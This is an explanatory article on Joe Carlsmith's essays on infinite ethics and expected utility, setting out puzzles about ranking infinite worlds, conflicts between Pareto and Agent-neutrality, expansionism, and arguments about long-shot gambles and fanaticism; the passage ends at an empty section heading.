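# Joe Carlsmith's "On infinite ethics" and "On expected utility"

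## What do the two works ask, and what does a reader need to know first?

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about worlds containing infinitely many people, or infinite amounts of happiness and suffering. Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. In the first three months of 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *On infinite ethics*, a long essay, and *On expected utility*, a four-part series.

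Both works first appeared on Carlsmith's blog, Hands and Cities. Carlsmith posted *On infinite ethics* on 30 January 2022 and copied it to the discussion forum LessWrong the next day. *On expected utility* followed in four parts. Part 1 appeared on 16 March, part 2 on 18 March, and parts 3 and 4 by 24 March, the date on a PDF of the whole series. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and finishing a doctorate at Oxford. Carlsmith later moved to the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, as described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

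"On infinite ethics" later became chapter 3 of Carlsmith's doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), under the title "Infinite ethics and the utilitarian dream". Vikram Balasubramanian rewrote parts 1 and 2 of "On expected utility" for the teaching site utilitarianism.net, where they became Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's guest essay *Expected Utility Maximization* (2024).

### The two questions

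"On infinite ethics" asks how to decide which of two infinite worlds is better, or which of two gambles that might produce such worlds. Carlsmith has practical reasons for asking. Some leading cosmologies describe a universe with infinitely many inhabitants. The speed of light and the growth of entropy seem to keep any one person's causal influence finite, so causing infinite effects would probably take new science, such as a method for making baby universes. But suppose that infinitely many near-copies of you face the same choice as you do. Your decision to give $5,000 and save a life is then strong evidence that they all give too, and some decision theories treat such evidence as a reason to act. On those theories, an ordinary donation already saves infinitely many lives. Even readers who find this too speculative have opinions about infinite worlds, since nobody would flip a coin to choose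 between creating an infinite heaven and creating an infinite hell.

Carlsmith endorses no complete theory of infinite ethics. Every ranking rule he examines leaves many choices unresolved, recommends something awful, or gives weight to facts that look morally irrelevant. Two principles that almost anyone would accept at first sight, which he calls Pareto and Agent-neutrality, contradict each other when populations are infinite. His practical advice is to help civilisation become wiser, so that people might later be able to work out a complete theory.

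"On expected utility" starts with a choice between (A) saving one life for certain and (B) taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saving nobody. Expected utility maximisers choose B, even though it will almost certainly save no one. Carlsmith asks why someone who faces such a choice only once should do the same. The usual quick answer is that B saves about ten times as many lives if you repeat it often enough, but that doesn't help a person choosing a career. He thinks the best answer lies in a family of theorems, which show that a person's choices meet certain attractive conditions of rationality exactly when that person acts like an expected utility maximiser. People often cite these theorems without explaining them, and much of the series tries to show informally how the proofs work, using simplified and finite versions.

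Carlsmith says he will not tackle fanaticism, which means accepting any sure loss for even a tiny chance of a good enough outcome. He finds the theorems "pretty compelling" taken together, but does not try to settle how much they support expected utility as an ideal. He also sets aside a dispute over whether the theorems bear on the danger from advanced AI.

### Expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Options A and B are both lotteries, A being the trivial kind with only one outcome. To find a lottery's expected utility, give each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. If every life counts equally, so that saving 1,000 lives is 1,000 times as good as saving one, the sums are:

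- A: 1 × 1 = 1
- B: (0.01 × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 10

Expected utility maximisation means choosing, or acting as if one chose, the option with the highest expected utility. In this example that option is B, which saves ten lives in expectation, compared with one for the alternative.

The result of that calculation depends mostly on how good we assume the outcomes are, which the theory doesn't tell us. Suppose instead that the value of saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 100). This utility function is bounded, meaning that no outcome can score above a fixed ceiling or below a fixed floor. Here the value approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving one life now scores about 0.0099, while a 1% chance of saving 1,000 scores about 0.0091, so the maximiser picks A. If we change the 100 to 1,000, B wins again, by roughly 0.0050 to 0.0010. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how soon the curve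 flattens, not just on whether it has a ceiling. Carlsmith suspects that bounded utility has something to do with the right response to fanaticism, but he says he has not worked the idea out and does not expect to like it.

The units of utility are arbitrary, since doubling every figure or adding seven to each doesn't change how the options rank. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities matter.

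Carlsmith also illustrates expected utility with what he calls the skyscraper model. The ground is a square, one unit on each side. Each possible outcome has a plot whose area is its probability, and a building on that plot as tall as the outcome's utility. Expected utility is the total volume of the buildings. Option A is a single storey covering the entire square. Option B is a thousand-storey tower on 1% of the square, with the rest left empty, and it has ten times the volume of A.

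The picture shows clearly what the theory disregards, which is whether the volume is spread flat or piled up in one corner. It works less well as an argument, because the piling-up is what people dislike about B. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian suggest that those who prefer A cannot see the top of the tower, because people grasp large numbers of lives poorly. That probably explains some of the resistance, but a person could see the whole tower and still dislike B because the rest of the lot is empty.

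The claim is that an ideally rational agent chooses *as if* maximising expected utility, so that an observer could write down probabilities and utilities that would lead to the same choices. Nobody has to do these sums before every choice. Carlsmith illustrates the point with a gardener who would like an afternoon walk but has heard that deer may come and eat the garden. Staying at home would keep them off. Suppose the garden is worth ten walks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a walk with the garden intact scores 1, staying in scores 0.9, and a walk during which the deer destroy the garden scores 0. If the chance of deer is *p*, walking has an expected utility of 1 − *p* and staying has 0.9, so walking is better when *p* is under 10%. Even a gardener who thinks no one can estimate that chance has to either go out or stay in, and going out is the choice of someone who puts it below 10%.

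Some patterns of preference can't be represented by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If someone prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies, the number for puppies would have to be both higher and lower than the number for mud.

### Adding up welfare without end

Expected utility theory doesn't specify what makes an outcome good. Total utilitarianism is one possible answer, on which a world is better the larger its total welfare. Two people at welfare 3 make a better world than one person at welfare 5, no matter who they are or when they live. With finitely many people, the total always exists and is the same whatever order you add in.

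Nearly all the infinite worlds in "On infinite ethics" have countably many people. An infinite set is countable if you can list its members as first, second, third and so on, with every member at some definite place in the list. The counting numbers are the simplest example. The real numbers form a larger infinity, because no list could contain them all. Carlsmith expects whatever principles work for countable infinities to fail for larger ones, but he mostly doesn't discuss the larger ones.

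Mathematicians say two sets have the same size if there is a bijection between them, which is a pairing that uses every member of each set exactly once. For example, the counting numbers can be paired with the even numbers by matching 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and in general *n* with 2*n*. Every counting number gets a partner and no even number is left out. In this sense there are as many even numbers as counting numbers, even though the even numbers omit all the odd ones. A finite set can't be paired this way with only part of itself.

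The same reasoning applies to people as to numbers. If one world contains an endless line of equally happy people, and a second contains the same line without its odd-numbered members, the people in the two worlds can be paired one-to-one with no one left over. By one natural test, the two worlds contain the same amount of happiness, even though the second is missing infinitely many happy people. Many of the problems in "On infinite ethics" start from this conflict.

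### People or days?

Adding up welfare also requires choosing what to add over, such as people, moments of a life, or regions of space-time. Philosophers call these locations of value. In a finite world, adding up welfare person by person gives the same total as adding it up day by day. Carlsmith adapts an example from a 1995 paper by Cain to show how badly this fails in infinite worlds.

In the *zone of suffering*, an endless line of immortal people all start out happy, at +1. On day 1 the first person becomes sad, at −1, and stays sad for ever. On day 2 the same happens to the second person, and so on down the line.

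| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | … |
| Day 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | … |
| Day 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

The world looks very good if we consider everyone on a single day, which is a row. Even on day 1,000,000, only a million people are sad, and infinitely many are happy. But it looks very bad if we follow one person through time, down a column, because each person has at most a finite number of happy days before an eternity of sad ones.

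The *zone of happiness* is the reverse of the zone of suffering. Everyone starts out sad, and one person a day becomes permanently happy. Each day has finitely many happy people and infinitely many sad ones, but each person is sad for only a finite time and then happy forever. Someone who compares the two worlds day by day will therefore rank the zone of suffering higher, while someone who compares them person by person will rank the zone of happiness higher.

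If we count only a finite part of each world, the sign of the total can depend on how many people and days we include. In the zone of suffering, the first 10 people over the first 10 days have a total welfare of −10, whichever way you add. But 20 people over 10 days come to +90, and 10 people over 20 days come to −110. Nothing in the story favours one of these choices over the others. We get a different result if we treat each day of each life as a location. Both worlds contain a countable infinity of happy person-days and a countable infinity of sad ones, so a bijection can match happy with happy and sad with sad, and by that test the two worlds are equal.

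Carlsmith prefers the zone of happiness for two reasons. He would rather live there, and choosing it fits the principle that if you can spare everyone infinite suffering and give them infinite happiness instead, you should. The first reason is hard to resist, since anyone who had to live through one of the two worlds would presumably share his preference. He allows that someone who gives priority to days rather than people could state a parallel principle about times. He replies that people seem to him morally more fundamental, which is plausible but closer to taking a side than to arguing for it.

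### Where the two works meet

"On infinite ethics" challenges what Carlsmith calls a utilitarian dream, which is to adopt a few simple ideas, such as expected utility theory and total utilitarianism, perhaps with the view that only pleasure and pain matter, and follow them wherever they go. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, approaching the same combination from decision theory, use the term "expectational utilitarianism" for applying expected utility maximisation to an impartial concern for welfare. In the thesis, Carlsmith identifies this combination as the most direct source of the moral case for making the long-term future the top priority.

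The two halves are separable. A person can maximise expected utility while caring about gardens and walks, or anything else, and an objection to adding up welfare doesn't affect that person. The objection matters more for the utilitarian of the dream, who relies on totalling welfare to give each world a number, which expected utility theory then weights by a probability. Option B scored 10 only because "a thousand lives saved" had a number to multiply. The zone of suffering has no such number until somebody chooses a location of value and an order in which to add, so a utilitarian offered a 1% chance of creating that world has nothing to multiply by 0.01.

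## Can worlds with infinitely many people be ranked?

Counting people rather than days doesn't give every infinite world a total. *On infinite ethics* describes a world with infinitely many people at welfare +2 and infinitely many at −1. If you keep counting one +2 and then two −1s, the running total goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 forever. The total rises without limit if you alternate between the two kinds, and falls without limit if you count three −1s after every +2. The people are the same each time, and they don't come in any particular order.

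Other worlds have a total, but improving people's lives may not change it. Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1, and you can raise them all to 2. The total is infinite either way, so someone who ranks worlds by their totals has no reason to do it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that if the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, nothing a person does can change either total, even ending a famine or causing a genocide. He calls this "infinitarian paralysis". Using average welfare instead doesn't help, because a finite change doesn't alter the average over infinitely many lives. Doubting that the universe is infinite doesn't help either, because any positive probability that it is infinite makes the expected total infinite or undefined for every action.

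Carlsmith isn't very worried by this. A utilitarian can ask how much welfare an action adds instead of how much the world contains. Raising ten people's welfare from 1 to 2 adds 10, however many other people there are. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) state this reply precisely and call it Sum of Differences. For each person, they subtract welfare in the second world from welfare in the first. If the differences add up to something positive in whatever order they are taken, the first world is better. Almost every proposal in the literature implies at least this much.

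But Sum of Differences gives no ranking when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. The donor with infinitely many near-copies faces this problem on decision theories that count the copies' choices. Infinitely many lives gain a great deal, infinitely many holidays are lost, and the sum again depends on the order in which we add. Nor does a world always improve when every gain is bigger than every loss. Suppose there are three infinite groups of people, at welfare levels 0, 1 and 2, and we raise the 0s to 2, lower the 1s to 0 and lower the 2s to 1. Everyone who gains gains 2, and everyone who loses loses only 1. But if we do the same twice more, everyone is back where they started, even though every gain was bigger than every loss at each step.

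### Pareto against Agent-neutrality

Perhaps we should start from weaker principles that don't involve adding up welfare. Under Carlsmith's version of Pareto, if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for infinitely many of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under agent-neutrality, two worlds are equally good if we can pair their people one to one, with equal welfare within each pair. Carlsmith adapts an example from a 1995 paper by Van Liedekerke to show that the two principles contradict each other.

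| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 | a7 | a8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| w2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

Pareto implies that w2 is better, because it is better for a3, a7, a11 and so on, and no worse for anyone. But Agent-neutrality implies that the worlds are equally good. We can pair the first person at 1 in w1 with the first person at 1 in w2, the second with the second, and so on, so that a5 goes with a3 and a9 with a5. We can pair the people at 0 in the same way. Both worlds have infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so nobody is left over.

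Carlsmith's impression is that most philosophers give up Agent-neutrality. One reason to do so is the appeal of Pareto. Another is a case in which someone adds a second endless line of people at −1 to an existing one. Under Agent-neutrality, this makes the world no worse, even though infinitely many more people are suffering. A different example supports keeping Agent-neutrality.

| Position in the line | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
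|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w3 | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| w4 (same people as w3) | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
| w7 (different people) | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |

Everyone in w4 is one unit better off than in w3, so Pareto ranks w4 higher. World w7 looks like w3 with new names, but it looks just as much like w4, because nothing fixes which of the new people stands at position 0. Since w4 is better than w3, w7 can't be exactly as good as both.

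People who keep Pareto usually respond by calling w7 incomparable with both w3 and w4, meaning that it is neither better, worse, nor equally good. Carlsmith objects with a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that ends in a sure loss. In his example, you are God, about to create w3. You pay $1 to create w4 instead, since infinitely many people gain. Someone then offers you w7 for w4, and you accept, as you may when two worlds are incomparable. Finally, you accept w3 for w7 on the same grounds, which leaves you with the world you began with and $1 less. (The essay prints "w8" in this last trade, a slip for w7.)

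The pump shows only that such an agent may lose money, because an agent who remembers having held w4 could refuse the last trade. Carlsmith replies that the agent would then be treating w7 as if it ranked with w4 rather than w3, without believing that it does.

### Weaker kinds of neutrality

Agent-neutrality is a strong condition because it covers rearrangements of welfare among infinitely many people. Economists often use a weaker condition, Finite Anonymity, on which swapping the welfare levels of finitely many people makes no difference. No finite number of swaps turns w1 into w2, so the contradiction disappears. For example, the "overtaking" rule satisfies both Pareto and Finite Anonymity. It puts people or generations in a fixed order and ranks one world above another if the first world's running total of welfare eventually stays ahead.

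But the order then matters, which hardly seems impartial. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, therefore prefer a different condition, Permutation Invariance. If you reshuffle the people in two worlds in the same way, the ranking of the two worlds must stay the same. This condition is also compatible with Pareto, but no complete ranking satisfies both. Goodman and Lederman credit the short argument for this to the philosopher Amanda Askell.

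Suppose A and B are two infinite groups with no members in common. In one world only the As are happy, and in another only the Bs. Swapping the As with the Bs turns each world into the other, so if the first were better, the second would be better too. If the worlds are comparable, they must therefore be equally good. The same argument applies if some of the As become unhappy but infinitely many stay happy, so this reduced A-world would also have to be as good as the B-world. The two A-worlds would then be equally good, which violates Pareto. Anyone who keeps Pareto and Permutation Invariance must accept that some worlds are incomparable, even if that exposes them to money pumps.

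Goodman and Lederman then consider worlds in which people have only finitely many different welfare levels, and add the condition that averaging each of two worlds with the same third world, person by person, never reverses their ranking. For these worlds, Sum of Differences makes every comparison that a theory can make without breaking one of the conditions. Four of the five proposals that Carlsmith reviews make more comparisons by using the order of people, their places in space-time, or their room numbers.

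### Averages and hyperreal numbers

The simplest proposal is to average the welfare of the first *n* people and rank worlds by the limit of that average as *n* grows. This ranks an endless line of people at +2 above an endless line at +1. But a finite change never moves the limit, so the method gives no reason to help a million people. The result also depends on the order in which people are counted. Infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1 average 1/2 if they alternate, but −1/4 if three −1s follow each +2. Some sequences have no limit at all. With 1, −3, 5, −7 and so on, the average alternates forever between 1 and −1.

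Bostrom explored a finer measure using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that still get bigger when you add 1. A world's value is the sequence of its running totals, treated as a single number. A line of 1s gives 1, 2, 3, …, an infinite number called ω. A line of 2s gives 2ω, and a line of 1s with a single 3 gives ω + 2. These values can be weighted by probabilities to compare gambles. For example, a gamble that yields ω with probability *p* and ω + 3 otherwise is better than a certain ω + 2 exactly when *p* is below a third.

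When each of two sequences is ahead of the other infinitely often, their ranking depends on which of many ultrafilters is chosen. An ultrafilter is a mathematical device that specifies which infinite sets of positions count as "almost all". For example, the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, … has running totals 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …, so it is better than, worse than, or equal to an empty world depending on the ultrafilter. Even with a fixed ultrafilter, rearranging the people can change the ranking.

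Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, deals with the arbitrary choice of ultrafilter by asserting only what holds on every ultrafilter and treating the rest as indeterminate. This ranks streams of welfare over time exactly as the overtaking rule does, although the hyperreals also give sizes and ratios. That largely answers Carlsmith's first complaint but leaves some worlds unranked, and it doesn't help with his second. Ord can't see how to apply the method to an unordered set of people. If welfare is spread through space, the method needs a privileged starting point, which physical space is widely thought to lack.

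### Expansionism

Expansionism compares two worlds from every starting point, so its ranking doesn't depend on choosing one. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed the basic idea in 1997. From each starting point, a region grows outwards at the same rate in every direction, and we compare the welfare inside it in the two worlds. One world is better if there is some fixed positive amount by which it eventually stays ahead, wherever the region starts.

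Bostrom illustrates the approach with an immortal who has always existed and always will. In one world the immortal's daily welfare alternates between 3 and 2, and in the other between 4 and 0. At any moment the immortal has enjoyed infinite welfare in both, so running totals from the beginning of time can't rank the worlds. But every stretch of four days or more contains more welfare in the first world.

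Expansionism only ranks worlds, but real choices involve gambles. Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2014 that we work out each gamble's expected value at each place, then compare the resulting lines of numbers as if they were worlds. A 50% chance of 1, 1, 1, 1, … and a 50% chance of 1, 2, 3, 4, … becomes 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, …, which expansionism can rank.

In *Infinite aggregation and risk*, Wilkinson (2020) found a serious problem with this method. In the example, humanity can adopt a new energy source that will benefit some people and then pollute the world forever. It is uncertain how long the source will take to start working, and more people benefit if it takes longer. The figures show each person's gain or loss compared with doing nothing.

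| Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/4 | 0 | +2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1/8 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected value | +1 | +1/4 | +1/16 | +1/64 | … |

Every expected value is positive, so Arntzenius's method recommends the energy source. Yet every possible outcome is a disaster, because the gains are finite while infinitely many later groups each lose 1 in total. Wilkinson proposes first adding up each outcome's differences from a baseline world, then weighting by probability. This method rejects the energy source, even though the source improves every person's prospects. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) show that this conflict also arises for many theories besides utilitarianism, so adjusting the arithmetic of either method can't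 remove it.

Carlsmith's own objections concern what expansionism values. In one example, he considers an endless line of planets, each a utopia, that will never interact with one another. If the planets all move an inch closer together, an expanding region takes in more utopias than before, and the surplus grows without limit. Expansionism therefore implies that the planets should be moved, even if this also creates any finite number of hellish worlds. The people in those worlds would suffer for a change that nobody on the original planets would notice.

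For the same reason, expansionism violates Pareto for people. In Askell's example, the same infinite population lives on an endless chain of islands. In the Balmy world, three in four people on each island are happy, and in the Blustery world, three in four are sad. Expansionists prefer Balmy. But the inhabitants can be distributed so that infinitely many are better off in Blustery and none is worse off. This is possible because infinitely many happy people are enough to fill either three in four places or one in four on every island. The people in the two worlds can also be matched one to one at equal welfare, so expansionism violates Agent-neutrality too.

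An expansionist can reply that Pareto should apply to places and times, not people. Carlsmith answers with another example, adapted from Arntzenius. Alice, Bob, Cindy and so on live in a single room, one after another, for ever. They could each have 100 happy years, or 1,000 slightly less happy years that add up to a better life. The long lives are better for every person, but the short ones are better at every time. Carlsmith again prefers the option that is better for the people. According to *Infinite utility* (2021), most writers since Cain's 1995 paper have also denied that times are the basic locations of value.

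Expansionism also leaves many worlds unranked. For example, it can't rank a line of 0s against a line with endless −1s to the left of a single 100 and endless 1s to the right. The total in a region that expands from near the 100 stays positive, while the total in one that expands from far enough to the left stays negative.

Carlsmith thinks the bigger gap is between worlds whose space-times don't match, such as one with two dimensions and one with four. Suppose A and B are two such space-times. One gamble gives a 99% chance of an A-world full of −1s and a 1% chance of a B-world full of 2s. A second gamble swaps the welfare levels. The second looks clearly better, but Arntzenius can't merge either gamble into a single line of numbers, because there is no way to match places in A with places in B. Defenders tend to suggest such cases will be rare in practice. Carlsmith replies that we should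 already give some probability to space-times that don't match, and even a tiny probability blocks the comparison.

Carlsmith still says expansionism is probably his current favourite. The gaps might shrink with more work, but the planets example is harder to explain away, because expansionists use spacing to rank worlds that Sum of Differences leaves unranked.

### Simplicity weights and the "four types" view

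Another approach keeps total utilitarianism but weights each person's welfare, with more weight for people whose location a shorter computer program could specify. If the weights add up to a finite number, an endless line of people, each with welfare 1, has a finite total. Carlsmith had heard this idea in conversation around the San Francisco Bay Area but couldn't find it written up.

The essay's example puts people in rooms numbered in binary and gives a room with *n* digits a weight of 1/2^(*n*+1). The sum of these weights is infinite, not 1 as the essay supposes. The two one-digit rooms contribute 1/2 in total, the two-digit rooms contribute 1/4, and each greater length adds another 1/4. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do add up to 1, and the objection still holds with them. One mildly happy person at +1 in the first room contributes +1/2, which exactly offsets the −1/2 from infinitely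 many people suffering at −1 in all the other rooms.

The weights distort finite cases too. If only four people exist, all equally happy, moving them from rooms 5–8 to rooms 1–4 makes the world sixteen times as good. Totals can also become infinite again. Welfare levels of 2, 4, 8, … cancel the shrinking weights, leaving 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and doubling everyone's welfare then doesn't change the total. One could avoid this by insisting that a momentary experience can contain only a limited amount of pleasure, but Carlsmith regards that as refusing to answer the question.

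The last proposal is Carlsmith's attempt at the most uncompromising utilitarian view, and he knows of nobody who holds it. It sorts worlds into four types: infinite pleasure with finite pain, infinite pain with finite pleasure, both infinite, and both finite. The agent maximises the probability of the first type minus the probability of the second.

In *Heaven + Speck*, infinitely many people live in bliss for ever, but each once gets a speck in the eye. In *Hell + Lollypop*, infinitely many people are tortured for ever, but each once gets to lick a lollypop. Both worlds contain infinite pleasure and infinite pain, so the view can't rank one above the other. Worse, it implies that we should give up Heaven + Speck for a gamble that will almost certainly lead to Hell + Lollypop but has a tiny chance of leading to a world containing just one barely conscious, slightly happy lizard that lives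 for ever.

Carlsmith finds this horrifying, and also unjustified on the view's own terms. If we match all the lizard's pleasure with all the pleasure in heaven, the specks remain as pure loss. But we can equally match the lizard's pleasure with everyone's first nanosecond in heaven. Some more of the bliss then outweighs the specks, and everyone still has an eternity of happiness left. Counting pleasure and pain gives no reason to prefer the first matching.

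All five proposals concern only countable infinities. The larger ones, where Carlsmith expects fresh trouble, form a series that never ends.

### What becomes of utilitarianism

Simple utilitarianism was appealing partly because it assured people that following it would always produce more expected pleasure. Carlsmith argues that infinite worlds remove this assurance. Even a devoted utilitarian willing to care only about infinite outcomes would not know which ones to aim for. Trying to rank them leads to exceptions, gaps and arbitrary-looking choices, much like those utilitarians used to criticise in other theories. Carlsmith concludes that simple utilitarianism should already lose some of its appeal as the theory people fall back on when others get complicated.

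That last step is disputable. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that when our predictable effects are finite, nearly all the proposed extensions let us reason as if only the affected part of the universe existed. A utilitarian can then judge famines and donations as usual, and Carlsmith allows that the best theory may look very utilitarian in finite cases. Choices with infinite predictable effects are harder. Tarsney and Wilkinson think these may include efforts to secure humanity's long-term survival, since our descendants might learn to create new universes.

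Neutrality about place and time is also in question. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, rely on the idea that it doesn't matter when a person lives, but expansionism and simplicity weights both make location matter. Expansionism doesn't imply that people count for less the further they are from us, which is what longtermists most need to deny, but Carlsmith thinks accepting it might make us question other intuitions about neutrality. Infinite worlds also raise doubts about the view, held by many utilitarians, that experiences are more basic than the people who have them. The obvious difference between Heaven + Speck and Hell + Lollypop is that every person's life is wonderful in the first and terrible in the second.

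Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't solve the problem. The proof that Pareto and Agent-neutrality conflict doesn't involve adding up anyone's welfare, so it applies to anyone who finds both principles plausible. A virtue ethicist with the power to create Heaven + Speck or Hell + Lollypop would also need a reason to choose the first. Many people believe we have special duties to family and friends but should otherwise do as much good as we can. Bostrom notes that the second part of this view leads to the same paralysis as utilitarianism.

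## Should a tiny chance of a vast good outweigh a smaller sure one?

People can agree about which outcomes are better and still disagree about how much risk to take for them. Everyone would rather save 1,000 lives than one, but not everyone would give up saving one life for certain (A) for a 1% chance of saving 1,000 (B).

### Why the long run doesn't settle it

The quick defence of B, the gamble, is that it saves more lives if you choose it often enough, but that can take many tries. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, you need 69 before you are more likely than not to have saved anyone. Expected utility maximisers also recommend B to someone who will only ever make one choice, and as Carlsmith points out, the long-run defence gives that person no reason to agree. Choosing a career is close to this case, since people do it only a few times.

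Repetition doesn't help when all the tries succeed or fail together. Suppose B works only if seven particular digits of pi are all odd, which has a probability of about 0.8% for someone who hasn't looked them up. If they aren't all odd, choosing B a million times will save no one.

Even if you take a gamble only once, other people who share your values may take similar ones, so the results could average out across the group. This doesn't help someone whose aims nobody shares, like Carlsmith's Bob, who wants to eat as many corn fritters as possible. A group's efforts can also all fail together. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and everyone works to stop it, there is a 95% chance that they are all wasting their time.

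### Three arguments for B

Carlsmith's basic reason for choosing B is that a chance to save 1,000 lives is worth taking, even though it will probably fail. He adds three arguments for people who find this hard to accept.

One argument in "On expected utility" builds a long-shot gamble out of coin flips. Carlsmith would give up saving one life for certain to take a coin flip that saves five, and would give up saving five for certain to take a coin flip that saves 15. Few people would call either trade reckless. But making the first trade, and then the second if the coin lands heads, amounts to swapping one certain life for a one-in-four chance of saving 15. It would be strange to accept the trades one at a time but refuse the same gamble when it is offered in advance. Someone who did so could lose money by paying to drop the second flip beforehand, then paying again to restore it after the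 first coin landed heads.

Suppose you are always indifferent between saving some number of lives for certain and a coin flip that saves twice as many. After seven such trades, you are indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 1-in-128 chance of saving 128. B offers a higher chance of saving more lives than that gamble, so B is also better than A, which saves one life for certain.

The argument still works if you demand more than twice as many lives at each flip, up to about 2.68 times as many. Someone who always wanted three times as many would need 2,187 lives after seven flips, and B offers only 1,000. The argument also assumes that a big enough prize always exists. With the bounded utility function mentioned earlier, on which saving *n* lives is worth *n*/(*n* + 100), no prize is big enough at the seventh flip.

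| Flips | Chance of success | Lives needed to match A, if all lives count equally | Lives needed to match A, if *n* lives are worth *n*/(*n* + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 64 | 173 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 128 | no number is enough |

Another argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. B saves all 1,000 people, including Bob, if you draw ball 1. Saving Bob on ball 2 instead would be just as good, because the two balls are equally likely. The same goes for moving Sally to ball 3 and John to ball 4. If you keep moving people until every ball saves ten, you have turned B into saving ten lives for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

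This assumes that the value of saving Bob doesn't depend on who else you save. Someone who wants to be sure of saving at least one person will disagree at the first step, because moving Bob to ball 2 raises the chance of saving somebody from 1% to 2%, which they would consider an improvement.

In the last argument, 1,000 people are drowning. Option A saves one, chosen at random, so each person has a 0.1% chance of living. Option B gives each a 1% chance. All 1,000 would ask you to choose B, and Carlsmith wonders in what sense someone who chooses A is helping them.

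The random choice matters here because if you knew that A would save Alice, she would want A. Some philosophers think knowing this makes a moral difference. Carlsmith disagrees, partly because it would mean that everyone should pay to stop you finding out whom A will save.

A reader of Carlsmith's post suggested that people also resist because the example feels like an emergency, and in an emergency it is sensible to doubt that the chance is really 1%. Carlsmith also allows that hesitation about real-life long shots may reflect something a simple estimate leaves out, such as how much the probability is likely to change as you learn more.

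### Valuing safety for its own sake

A person can believe the 1% figure and still prefer A. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives a precise rule for this preference, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The theory applies a risk function, *r*, to probabilities before multiplying them by utilities, so a chance *p* of a prize with utility *u*, and otherwise nothing, is worth *r*(*p*) × *u*.

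If *r*(*p*) = *p*², which suits a cautious person, and every life counts equally, A is still worth 1, but B is worth only 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. This person can answer the coin-flip argument, because a flip now counts for a quarter instead of a half and so must offer four times as many lives to make up for the risk. The urn argument fails too. Moving Bob to ball 2 raises B's value from 0.1 to 0.1002, and later moves raise it further, so the ten certain lives at the end are worth far more than B was.

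The argument from the drowning people's preferences is harder to answer. Even if all 1,000 are as cautious as the rescuer, each prefers a 1% chance of living to a 0.1% chance. A rescuer who chooses A overrules all of them to be sure of saving somebody. The principle that we should do what improves everyone's prospects is open to dispute, and it can go badly wrong with infinitely many people, as in Wilkinson's energy source example. But it is difficult to reject with only 1,000 people. Still, it supports a long shot only when everyone affected would want it, which is not true of many gambles.

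### From coin flips to fanaticism

The chain of coin flips need not stop at seven. Twenty flips bring the chance of success below one in a million, and 100 bring it to about one in 10³⁰. Suppose that for every outcome there is another so much better that you would trade the first for a 50% chance of the second. Then for any certain good and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough that you would gamble for it, a conclusion known as fanaticism. Carlsmith calls this a red flag, but he notes that any good argument for maximising expected utility will also lead to fanaticism if utility has no upper limit.

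Risk weighting doesn't stop a tiny chance of a vast good from outweighing a smaller sure one. If a probability *p* gets the weight *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance is still better than the sure thing when the prize is more than a trillion times as good. If utility is unbounded, there is such a prize.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility. In their story, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering tickets for ten times as many years, each with a probability 0.1% lower than the last. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

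If you think each trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is worse than the first, you have to deny that "better than" is transitive. Otherwise you must be either reckless or timid. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid person reaches a point where no prize is large enough to make up for a slight fall in probability.

### The costs of refusing

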